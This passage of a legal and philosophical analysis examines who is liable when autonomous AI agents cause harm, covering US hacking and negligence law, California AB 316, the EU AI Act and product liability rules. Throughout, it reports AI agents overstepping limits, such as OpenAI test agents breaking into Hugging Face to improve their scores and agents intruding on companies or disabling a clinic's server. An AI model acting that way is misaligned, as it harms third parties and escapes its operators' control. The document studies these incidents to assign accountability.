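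Prosecutors might also argue wilful blindness, the doctrine that people who deliberately avoid learning a fact count as knowing it. Under the Supreme Court's 2011 test, the defendant must believe that the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, describes the doctrine as most relevant when a user gives a capable agent a vague goal and avoids asking how it gets results. If nobody could reasonably have expected the agent's behaviour, intent becomes much harder to prove, though ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that.

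OpenAI had warnings and had left safeguards out, but its staff investigated the July outage and closed the routes they found, so it is hard to argue that they deliberately avoided the facts. The case is stronger against the executives who answered a complaint about monitoring with a release schedule, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they believed an intrusion was highly probable. Wilful blindness can also substitute for knowledge, but the Act requires intentional access, so a company can be reckless in the ordinary sense without committing the offence of reckless damage. Raj therefore seems to have the stronger argument about these offences as they stand.

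### What the authorities have done

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, before the intrusions became public. Cohen and colleagues report that it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to illegally access or damage computers. An executive order can't change what prosecutors have to prove in these cases.

The officials who would enforce the law have been cautious. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that test, OpenAI and Anthropic face little risk. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law, but this left open whether anyone had. According to Tucker, the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation by 24 September,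 and there was still no publicly known prosecution over the test intrusions in early December.

Hugging Face hasn't gone to court either. On 31 July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but that Hugging Face would not sue at that time (Asharq Al-Awsat, *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?*, 2026). The Act allows two years for a civil claim, so the company could still sue until about July 2028.

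Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and held a hearing on 30 September. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators.

A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would amend the Act to address this. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), operators would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would face the same liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that the agent could hack. Nobody would need to have intended the access, and nobody who has read AISI's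 Zero Energy results could deny knowing that frontier models can hack. It is fair to question whether people should go to prison for failing to take "reasonable" precautions when hardly anyone agrees yet on what those are. The bill couldn't criminalize the July intrusions, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

### Suing for carelessness

Victims can also sue under the Act, but only over a violation, so they too must prove that the access was intentional. The Act also excludes claims for negligent software design, which would be the bookkeeper's most natural complaint against the developer.

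One civil case under the Act involves an AI agent. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose browser used customers' passwords to shop for them on Amazon, and a court ordered a temporary stop. Perplexity appealed, and the order was on hold in July 2026. In an advisory, Alston & Bird concludes from the case that courts can apply existing rules to agents. The case is easier than the payroll case, though, because Amazon alleged that the access continued after Amazon had expressly forbidden it.

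The bookkeeper would have a stronger claim under state negligence law. She would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. She would not have to prove that anyone wanted the agent in her server. In California, the default rule is that everyone must use ordinary care in managing their property, and the retailer's agent was running on the retailer's machines.

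In 1947, Judge Learned Hand proposed a well-known way to think about breach. A careful person would take a precaution if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Suppose an engineer needs an hour, costing $100, to block the agent from every machine outside the retailer's network, and that without the block there is a 0.2% chance of an intrusion costing $200,000.

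*P* × *L* = 0.002 × $200,000 = $400

The precaution costs less than the $400 it saves on average, so skipping it was careless. Juries rarely do such arithmetic, and *P* would be the hardest figure to establish. But the formula includes the cost of the precaution and the size of the loss, both of which Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame leaves out.

The defendant's best argument would be that nobody could have foreseen the intrusion. Courts usually ask whether somebody could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. That is close to the standard by which responsibility can be traced to OpenAI's decision to restart its tests. The argument gets weaker each month as more reports are published of agents breaking into other people's systems.

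American courts also often refuse to award damages for negligence that causes only financial loss. In 2019, California's Supreme Court rejected claims from businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak forced residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood, because the leak had not injured the businesses' owners or damaged their property. The bookkeeper would have to persuade a court that a crashed server is damaged property, or that she had a special relationship with the retailer. She might be able to show such a relationship because she is one of its suppliers, but her other clients' unpaid employees probably couldn't. The patient who received the wrong antibiotic doesn't face this obstacle, because her injury was physical.

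If the bookkeeper wins, the careless party pays, most likely the deployer, which decided what the agent could reach. An outside tester acting as operator would pay if it had skipped a check, and the developer would pay if it had carelessly trained or released the model. A California jury can divide fault among them, and assign a share to the bookkeeper for reusing a password, in percentages that add up to 100. Kiener rejects this idea of responsibility as a fixed total to be divided.

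### An employer without an employee

Under the second route, an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's legal wrong, such as negligence, even if the employer wasn't careless. The victim must prove both the wrong and that the employee committed it in the course of the job. If the engineer was careless in leaving the agent alone all night, the retailer pays for the resulting harm.

An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee did something wrong. Software owes no duties and cannot be negligent, so the retailer cannot be held liable for the agent in the same way. There is still an argument for treating the agent as an employee, because it was trying to do a task the retailer gave it, and a retailer that gains from cheap overnight labour should perhaps bear the cost when that labour goes wrong. A court could compare the agent's actions with what a careful human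 tester would have done, but that would be a new rule.

The test of whether the act was part of the job fits no better. Courts distinguish an employee who takes a small detour from one who has gone off on private business, partly by asking whom the employee was trying to serve. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get a better score on OpenAI's test. The attack therefore looks like part of the job, even though OpenAI would have strongly objected to it.

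It is also unclear who the employer would be. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an ordinary agency relationship has two parties, but an AI agent also has a developer, which limits what the agent will do for anyone. An estate agent doesn't come with instructions from a third party that the client has never read. For mistakes by the human operators, Anthropic could argue that only Irregular is liable for an error by Irregular, because those who hire an independent contractor usually aren't liable for the contractor's negligence. There are exceptions for unusually dangerous work, which might include a hacking test with no safeguards.

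### Tigers, dogs and dynamite

Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offers Tucker another comparison. If a tiger's owner leaves its cage unlocked, the owner is responsible for what the tiger does, even without wanting it to hurt anyone. This is a sound account of negligence, but the law on tigers is tougher. Someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm its dangerous nature causes, even if the lock was excellent, so the victim needs to prove only that the defendant kept the animal and that the harm came from that dangerous nature.

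The traditional rule for dogs is milder. The owner is strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that this particular dog was unusually dangerous. A previous bite gives the owner notice. By July 2026 the models had harmed several companies, which could similarly give their developers notice, but developers replace models every few months. A lawyer could argue either way about whether notice about Mythos 5 carries over to Mythos 5.1, which did less harm in Anthropic's simulated test but was far from harmless.

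A similar rule covers unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The victim must prove that the activity carries a high risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, that it is not in common use, and that it caused the injury. Few organisations test a frontier model's hacking skills without safeguards, so that testing might qualify. Running ordinary defence agents probably would not, since companies now sell similar products to small businesses. Both rules deal mainly with injury to people and property, so they would help a patient more than a bookkeeper. Whoever kept the animal or carried on the activity pays, which usually means the deployer or operator, who in OpenAI's test was also the developer.

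Courts would have to stretch these rules to cover software, and some lawmakers would rather write new ones. Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury, according to *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan that would make developers pay for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A separate bill from Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin would classify AI systems as products. People harmed by an agent would still have to show something like a defect, which is difficult when the agent got into a server because it was good at its job.

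### The defence that California abolished

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in a civil suit that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm".

Legislators acted even though an official analysis, the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had used the argument successfully. The analysis mentions Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a grieving passenger wrong advice about a discount. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay.

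Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Late amendments addressed this, so a defendant can still offer evidence about causation and foreseeability, raise any other defence, and argue that another person or organisation was at fault.

In the payroll case, the retailer could no longer argue in court that the agent's actions were not the retailer's. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent using a stored password on a supplier's server, that the bookkeeping firm had reused the password, or that the developer had trained the model badly. The developer could make similar arguments about the retailer. The bookkeeping firm would still have to prove duty, breach, causation and a loss that the law compensates.

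Matthias's conclusion is therefore no defence in California, but a defendant can still offer his premises as evidence. A defendant who shows that the harm was truly unforeseeable may defeat a negligence claim, and then nobody pays. AB 316 does seem to prevent a jury from assigning, say, 40% of the fault to the agent, a share the victim would never collect. It covers only civil claims, so it does not change the intent requirement in federal criminal law.

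### The dispute over an exemption

In September 2026, people were debating whether AI companies should be liable at all. On 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that he opposed a "liability exemption", which he said the labs were asking for. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reports his view that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to make creators liable for what they build. A week later, Bessent called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management", according to Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*. He objected that the labs were warning of catastrophe while asking the government for a "liability shield".

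Hawley attacked a different request, accusing the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law. Such an exemption could let competitors legally agree to slow down, but it would not by itself stop Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. The two requests are easy to confuse, and a politician who opposes both has little reason to distinguish them.

The administration prefers lawsuits to new rules, but this works only if victims can win them. According to Stanciuc, the law professor Gabriel Weil fears that an agent might do something for which a human could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". This is about right for the hacking law but overstated if it includes negligence. However, the rule on financial losses prevents some victims from suing for negligence too, and refusing to exempt the companies from liability doesn't help victims who have no claim.

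Victims also have to know about the intrusion. Two of the companies Claude broke into hadn't noticed, and a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to tell the victims. On 9 October, after the false murder tip became public, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to report incidents immediately and remedy any harm. It then put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

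By November the task force was urging federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This protection is much narrower than the shield Bessent described, because it would not cover victims' claims for compensation. It may also be too narrow to produce full reports, since a company that honestly reported which warnings it ignored would give victims the evidence they need to prove negligence.

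## European law and official guidance that assign duties by role

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, gives companies duties in advance according to their role, and regulators can enforce them even if no victim comes forward. American law mostly depends on a victim noticing an intrusion and proving whose carelessness caused it. A separate EU directive on defective products lets some injured people claim compensation without proving fault. Neither EU law fits security agents well, especially when they do harm during a test.

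### Providers, deployers and operators

Under the AI Act, a provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for professional purposes. "Operator" is the Act's collective term for providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The Act has no separate term for the people who give an agent its task and watch it.

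| Role in a security incident | Name in the AI Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model and, if it is among the most capable, assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
| Company that sells a finished agent | Provider of an AI system | If the system is high-risk, make it safe to oversee, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents |
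| Deployer | Deployer | If the system is high-risk, follow the instructions, appoint competent overseers and keep logs |
| Operator | The people to whom the deployer assigns oversight | None of their own |

These roles can change. If the retailer in the payroll case had built its own testing agent on someone else's model, it would have been both the agent's provider and its deployer. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties. An outside firm such as Irregular might count as a deployer if it runs the agent under its own authority.

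The AI Act divides responsibility between provider and deployer through a manual, as Matthias describes for ordinary machines. The provider of a high-risk system must write instructions that describe its limits, and the deployer must follow them. The Act partly allows for errors in these instructions by requiring the provider to keep collecting evidence of how the system behaves after the sale.

### Human oversight, and when the duty begins

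The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support they need. The two analysts in the clinic example had only a few seconds for each action, which is hardly adequate support, so under this standard the failure would be the hosting company's, not theirs.

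But the clinic's agent is probably not a high-risk system. The Act's high-risk list includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but an explanatory passage at the front of the Act excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity. The exclusion makes much less sense for an agent that can disable a clinic's server than for a virus scanner, which rarely endangers anyone. A police agent that decides which burglary reports get a visit is more likely to count as high-risk, because the list includes systems that set priorities for emergency responders.

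The oversight duties have not started either, because EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems. The new timetable follows.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties and impose fines |
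| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027, originally August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems listed by use, such as policing |
| 2 August 2028, originally August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as lifts |

Even then, the rules may suit agents poorly. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that the EU wrote its framework for human operators and static software. They describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where about 17,000 people had more than 1.5 million agent accounts, nearly ninety each on average. A person can have full authority over that many agents and still not know what any of them is doing. The Act does require oversight to match a system's autonomy and risks, so regulators could demand tighter limits on what such agents can do, but it is uncertain whether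 they will read it that way.

Another EU law, the NIS 2 Directive, already requires hosting companies to manage cybersecurity risks and requires their managers to approve the measures. It mainly protects the companies' services, but an agent that takes customers offline is arguably a risk to those services.

### Duties on the most capable models

The Act's most relevant duties for the 2026 intrusions apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. Such risks include loss of control and cyber offence, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents without undue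 delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

A serious incident, as the Act defines it, involves one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The clinic's patient would meet this definition. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to fit because it did little lasting damage.

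A voluntary code of practice fills some of this gap. Companies that sign it promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories. This deadline is weak because it starts only when the company finds out. Anthropic learned in August of a break-in that had happened in January, so a report within five days of discovery would still have come seven months after the break-in. Providers of high-risk systems will have up to 15 days to report most incidents and 10 days after a death, also counted from when they become aware of the incident.

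### Research, defence and national security

The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore does not cover Sparrow's autonomous aircraft, even if a private company built it. The exclusion depends on how the system is used, so the Act would apply if an ordinary police force borrowed a military agent to patrol a city.

The research exclusions matter more for the incidents of 2026. One covers systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Another covers research, testing and development before a product goes on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. An internal research prototype led the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI has a respectable argument that the Act didn't apply to the prototype.

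Lawmakers had good reasons for these exclusions. Researchers need to try things that would be unacceptable in a product, and a product that nobody can buy usually can't hurt anybody. But a security agent that can get out of the laboratory can do harm without being sold. An unreleased model may even be more dangerous than a released one, because its developer hasn't finished testing it and may have left out the safeguards.

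The Commission could reply that the exclusion for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A test that deliberately gives agents access to the open internet seems to fit that description. OpenAI's test fits it less well, because the Act defines real-world tests as taking place outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI thought it was running a simulation. But it would be odd if a company could escape the rule because it had isolated its test badly.

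A better reply is that providers must assess risks from a model's development as well as from its sale. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. The duty to assess risks could therefore cover OpenAI's prototype if it was a later version of a model already on sale, but the argument is much weaker if the prototype came from an entirely new training run. In the case of the false murder tip, Claude Haiku 4.5 was already a commercial product, so the question of release does not arise, but one false tip is hardly a large-scale harm.

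### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

Commission officials said on 31 July that they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about the intrusions (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Lawyers were already disputing whether the Act applied (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

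On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). People familiar with the matter said that the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

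The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide yearly sales, or €15 million if that is higher. Being American does not exempt the companies. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request or giving misleading answers can bring a fine by itself. But the intrusions took place in July or earlier, before the power to fine began on 2 August, so the companies may well argue that the Commission can't punish them for those intrusions. By that date, the duties already applied to newer models, while providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

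A fine wouldn't compensate Hugging Face, because the money would go to public funds. An investigation could still help establish who knew what, because the Commission can demand documents about the May and June warnings, which OpenAI's outside reviewers did not examine.

### Software as a defective product

The new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It treats software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. EU countries must write the new directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date.

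A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage of a kind the directive covers. They don't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The manufacturer is normally liable, and so is the maker of a defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU.

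The directive covers a case much like Matthias's lift. Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after the sale. An explanatory passage adds that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product with the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" and that behaviour causes harm. The lift company could therefore not escape liability simply because the lift had changed its own parameters.

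Proving a defect in a large AI model could be very hard, so the directive also shifts some of the burden. A court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

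The manufacturer can still escape liability, on grounds Matthias would recognise, if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although countries can limit this defence. A company can't plead that its own staff had not read the research. After the incidents of 2026, the defence would be difficult to use for an agent that attacks the wrong target.

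### The clinic's patient and the hacked company

Suppose the clinic was in the EU and the agent reached the market after the new rules began. The patient with the allergic reaction could claim against the agent's developer for her injury. The criminals who hijacked the server and the doctor who prescribed the antibiotic also contributed, but a third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the developer owes her. The developer would have to pursue them separately for a share.

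She would still have to show a defect. She could argue that patients are entitled to expect a defence agent to check whether it is about to cut off medical records, at least when a milder measure would stop the attack. The developer could answer that the agent did what its customers bought it to do, and that the hosting company failed to label the clinic's server. That answer might succeed if the agent had an approval setting and the instructions recommended using it. She could not easily get a presumption of defect by pointing to a breach of the AI Act's oversight rules, because those rules probably don't cover an agent built only for cybersecurity.

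The directive usually gives the patient no claim against the hosting company, which only used the agent. That changes if the company built the agent for its own use, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it. Otherwise she would have to prove under national law that the company was careless, much as she would in an American negligence case. She could therefore lose her case against the developer because the hosting company had misused the agent, and then have to bring a new case against the hosting company with a heavier burden of proof.

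Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so a hacked company such as Hugging Face has no claim, however defective the agent was. A bookkeeper who traded as an individual could sue, but not for her server or payroll files, because the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes or the loss of data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as her clients' employees getting their wages two days late.

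The directive may also not cover harm from an unreleased model, because a manufacturer is not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, meaning that it never supplied it or used it commercially in the EU. The developer of a prototype running on American machines has probably done neither. If the prototype escaped and disabled a European clinic's server, an injured patient might have no claim under the directive, but could have claimed if the model had already been released. This distinction doesn't make sense for an agent because, unlike a prototype car locked in a garage, it can reach the clinic remotely before its release.

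### What the withdrawn directive would have added

In 2022 the Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. It would also have let courts presume that a defendant's fault caused the AI system's behavior, if the claimant proved the fault and showed that it had probably influenced the system and that the system had caused the damage.

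Companies could have used these rules, so Hugging Face would have gained more from them than from the product directive. If it had proved that OpenAI broke a duty of care by running a test without monitors, it might not have had to prove exactly how the missing monitors led to the break-in. But a claimant would still have had to prove fault, and for systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption of causation would have applied only if a court thought causation excessively hard to prove. Because the rules were withdrawn, such claims depend on the national laws of 27 countries, which differ.

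### Official guidance on agents

Several bodies have also published advice on who should be responsible for agents. On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and allied agencies, including the American cybersecurity agency CISA, published guidance that recommends human approval for high-impact actions. It also treats accountability as one of five kinds of risk, because agents make decisions that are difficult to inspect and leave logs that are difficult to read. The guidance is therefore most useful for what Veluwenkamp calls an epistemic gap. It is less helpful when the logs are clear but three companies dispute which of them is responsible.

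Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is more specific about roles. It recommends that an organisation deploying an agent divide responsibilities among its leaders, product teams, security staff and users, and set out in contracts what it expects from the model's developer and the suppliers of its tools. It also recommends checking whether human approvals work in practice, since people who approve many requests tend to stop reading them. In the payroll case, such a contract might have stated who had to confine the agent to the retailer's network, but it would not have bound the bookkeeper.

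Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports on a policy brief from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computing professionals. According to the brief, no existing case law determines whether the model's provider, the deploying company or the user is responsible when an agent causes harm. This is slightly too strong, since the Canadian tribunal in the Air Canada case made the airline, as deployer, pay for its chatbot's bad advice. But that chatbot only gave advice, while the ACM's example is an agent that deleted a company's entire production database.

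The ACM asks for audit trails and for standards on how people delegate authority to agents. It also points out that users often can't see or revoke their agents' permissions. This is a good objection to Singapore's suggestion that users should bear some responsibility, because these users don't meet the control condition for responsibility.

### What 272 experts thought

The guidance from CISA and Singapore puts most of the work on the deployer, while a panel of experts put more of it on developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants rated only the risks they knew about,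 and 103 claimed expertise in attacks on AI systems.

They scored each role's responsibility for addressing 24 risks, from 1 for "not at all responsible" to 5 for "primarily responsible".

| Role | Responsibility across most risks |
|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose AI | Median of 4–5 |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Median of 4–5 |
| Deployer | Moderate to high |
| Provider of computing power or data | Comparatively low, though moderate to high for many risks |
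| User | Moderate at most in the main results, moderate to high for many risks in the discussion |
| People affected by AI | Median of 2–3 |

The scores for developers reached consensus for most risks. Saeri and colleagues define consensus as at least 90% of the answers falling within one point of the median, with a majority choosing the median itself. Users and affected people received the highest scores for vulnerability.

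The study's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, calls this mismatch "a responsibility gap", though it is a different problem from Matthias's. The experts thought there were plenty of responsible parties, but that other people would get hurt. A developer can then save money by taking risks with other people's safety, which gives governments a reason to use fines and liability.

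Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of how far someone should lead in dealing with a risk, how able they are to deal with it, and how much they contribute to the harm. Because each score combines all three, it doesn't measure blame. A 5 for developers could mean that they cause most of the danger, or only that they have the best engineers. The study closed before the intrusions of 2026, and its list of roles had no category for outside testers such as Irregular. Only nine participants said they worked at a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities, which may have made it easier for the group to agree that the companies should do more.

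### When the responsible party does not control the deployment

One participant thought the consensus on security was wrong. This expert argued that the deployer should answer for the weakness because it lies in the whole system rather than in the model, and that no system can be expected to secure itself. Another, writing about privacy, thought responsibility should go to whoever controls the exposure. That is usually the deployer, which chooses what data to send, how long to keep it and which suppliers to use.

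NHI Mgmt Group, which sells training on managing the accounts that machines use, makes the same criticism of the study. It argues that developers shape an agent's initial behaviour but don't continuously monitor which tools it uses or how far it strays from its task. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since its courses are for organisations that deploy agents. But the payroll case supports it, since a developer held responsible for every customer's network might reasonably answer that it has never seen them.

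The objection has less force when the developer runs the model on its own computers, as OpenAI and Anthropic usually do for their customers. A knife manufacturer loses control of a knife when it sells it, but the developer of a hosted model receives every request and can watch for signs of an attack, change the model's behaviour quickly or cut a customer off. The Product Liability Directive partly reflects this difference, because a manufacturer that can still update its software can't defend itself by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is more like the knife manufacturer.

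Even the developer of a hosted model sees only part of what happens. It may see an agent log in to a server without knowing who owns the server or whether the customer has permission to test it. The deployer knows this or can find out, but can't see how the model was trained or how often it ignored limits in earlier tests. Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility among many parties can create an "accountability sink", where nobody is responsible. The risk is smaller if each party is accountable for what it alone could have known or changed.

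## Proposals to accept responsibility without fault or assign it to the agent

Dividing duties among developers, deployers and operators shows who is at fault only if one of them has neglected a duty. Suppose the hosting company in the clinic case had labelled its customers' servers, tested its agent for months and made it ask an analyst before any shutdown that could hurt someone. If the agent then misread one label in a way nobody had seen before and cut off the patient's records anyway, the patient would still end up in intensive care, but everyone involved would have a good excuse.

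*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no proposed solution to the moral side of this problem has won enough agreement to settle it. Some philosophers would let a person volunteer for responsibility, and others look for someone with a close enough tie to the machine to hold responsible. A few would give duties to the machine itself. Danaher thinks it is sometimes better to leave the responsibility gap open.

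### Signing for the agent in advance

Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything an army does in a war, but they think he overlooked the possibility that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance. Before a weapon goes into action, this person would sign what they call a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever it does. The signer needs no other connection with the weapon's actions. In exchange for the prestige of an office, the signer gives up some freedom to a machine that nobody can predict.

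In the clinic case, the hosting company's head of security might sign to accept responsibility before the agent went live. The patient would then know whom to hold responsible, without having to show that the head of security had done anything wrong. The signature might also prevent harm, since anyone who expects to take the blame for an agent's mistakes has a reason to test it properly. A later version of the proposal, which covers all robots, emphasizes this deterrent effect.

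Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard made a similar proposal in 2022, which they call a moral gambit. They hold that blame is normally fair only if a person intended the effect, caused it, understood what it would mean and was free to choose otherwise. When a machine is unpredictable, only the last of these conditions is clearly met. One of their examples is a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if it never malfunctions, the people who send it in can't know what it will encounter, so they can't predict exactly what it will do.

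People who design or deploy such a machine make the gambit when they go ahead anyway, hoping nothing bad will happen but agreeing to take the blame if it does. Taddeo and Blanchard want individuals to accept this blame as a judgement on their own character, not as representatives of an organisation. Erskine, who would also hold states and companies responsible, would presumably find that too narrow.

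Taddeo and Blanchard allow the gambit only for weapons whose purpose is not to kill or permanently injure anyone, such as systems that disable equipment. A network defence agent would seem to qualify, since its purpose is to stop attacks. But they concede that a system with a harmless purpose can still kill. An agent's purpose is therefore a poor guide to how much harm its mistakes can do, as the serious harm to the clinic's patient shows.

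A more basic objection to both proposals is that the signature seems to make no difference to blame. If the head of security took an unreasonable risk, she is to blame whether or not she signed. If the risk was reasonable and she took every precaution, the signature would have to make her blameworthy when nothing else does.

### What a signature can create

In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener assumes for the sake of argument that AI creates responsibility gaps, and asks whether people could close them by declaring that they take responsibility. Words alone can sometimes change what people owe one another. For example, a company makes it permissible for strangers to break into its network just by agreeing to a test. Kiener rejects Champagne and Tonkens's view that a commander can accept liability to blame and punishment in advance, but he thinks people can make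 themselves answerable before or after the harm.

Taking responsibility for a wrong does not seem to make a person culpable for it. A man who confesses to his sister's theft may go to prison for it, but anyone who learned the truth would stop blaming him for stealing. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the British foreign secretary, Lord Carrington, took responsibility and resigned. An official inquiry later found no reason to blame the government for the invasion. Many people admired Carrington for resigning, which would be odd if doing so had made him culpable.

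Someone can take on a duty to explain simply by saying so, just as an insurer takes on a duty to pay for accidents it had nothing to do with. The head of security's signature could therefore entitle the patient to an explanation, an apology and, if the company funds it, compensation. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, it could close the moral accountability gap but not the culpability gap. Closing even the first gap depends on what she knows. An executive who signs for an agent without ever studying it will have little to say when the patient's family asks what happened, so a useful signature has to include a promise to find out.

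The signer also has to be free to refuse. Suppose the monitoring firm makes each analyst tick a box accepting responsibility for the agent at the start of every shift. A new analyst who needs the job will tick it, though she gets no high office in exchange and can't change the agent's settings. Champagne and Tonkens's requirement that the signer have high standing would exclude her, but the later version of their proposal lets the person who activates the robot sign, and in an ordinary company that person is often junior.

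*Meaningful human command* (2023) adds a "cooked" apple to the familiar "bad apple", meaning a sane and rational soldier who ends up as a moral crumple zone when the information is too complex to handle. A head of security who signs for an agent might end up in the same position. A fair test for any signature is whether the person could have refused without losing her job and could have kept the agent switched off. The head of security probably passes, though perhaps not if the chief executive has already announced the launch date.

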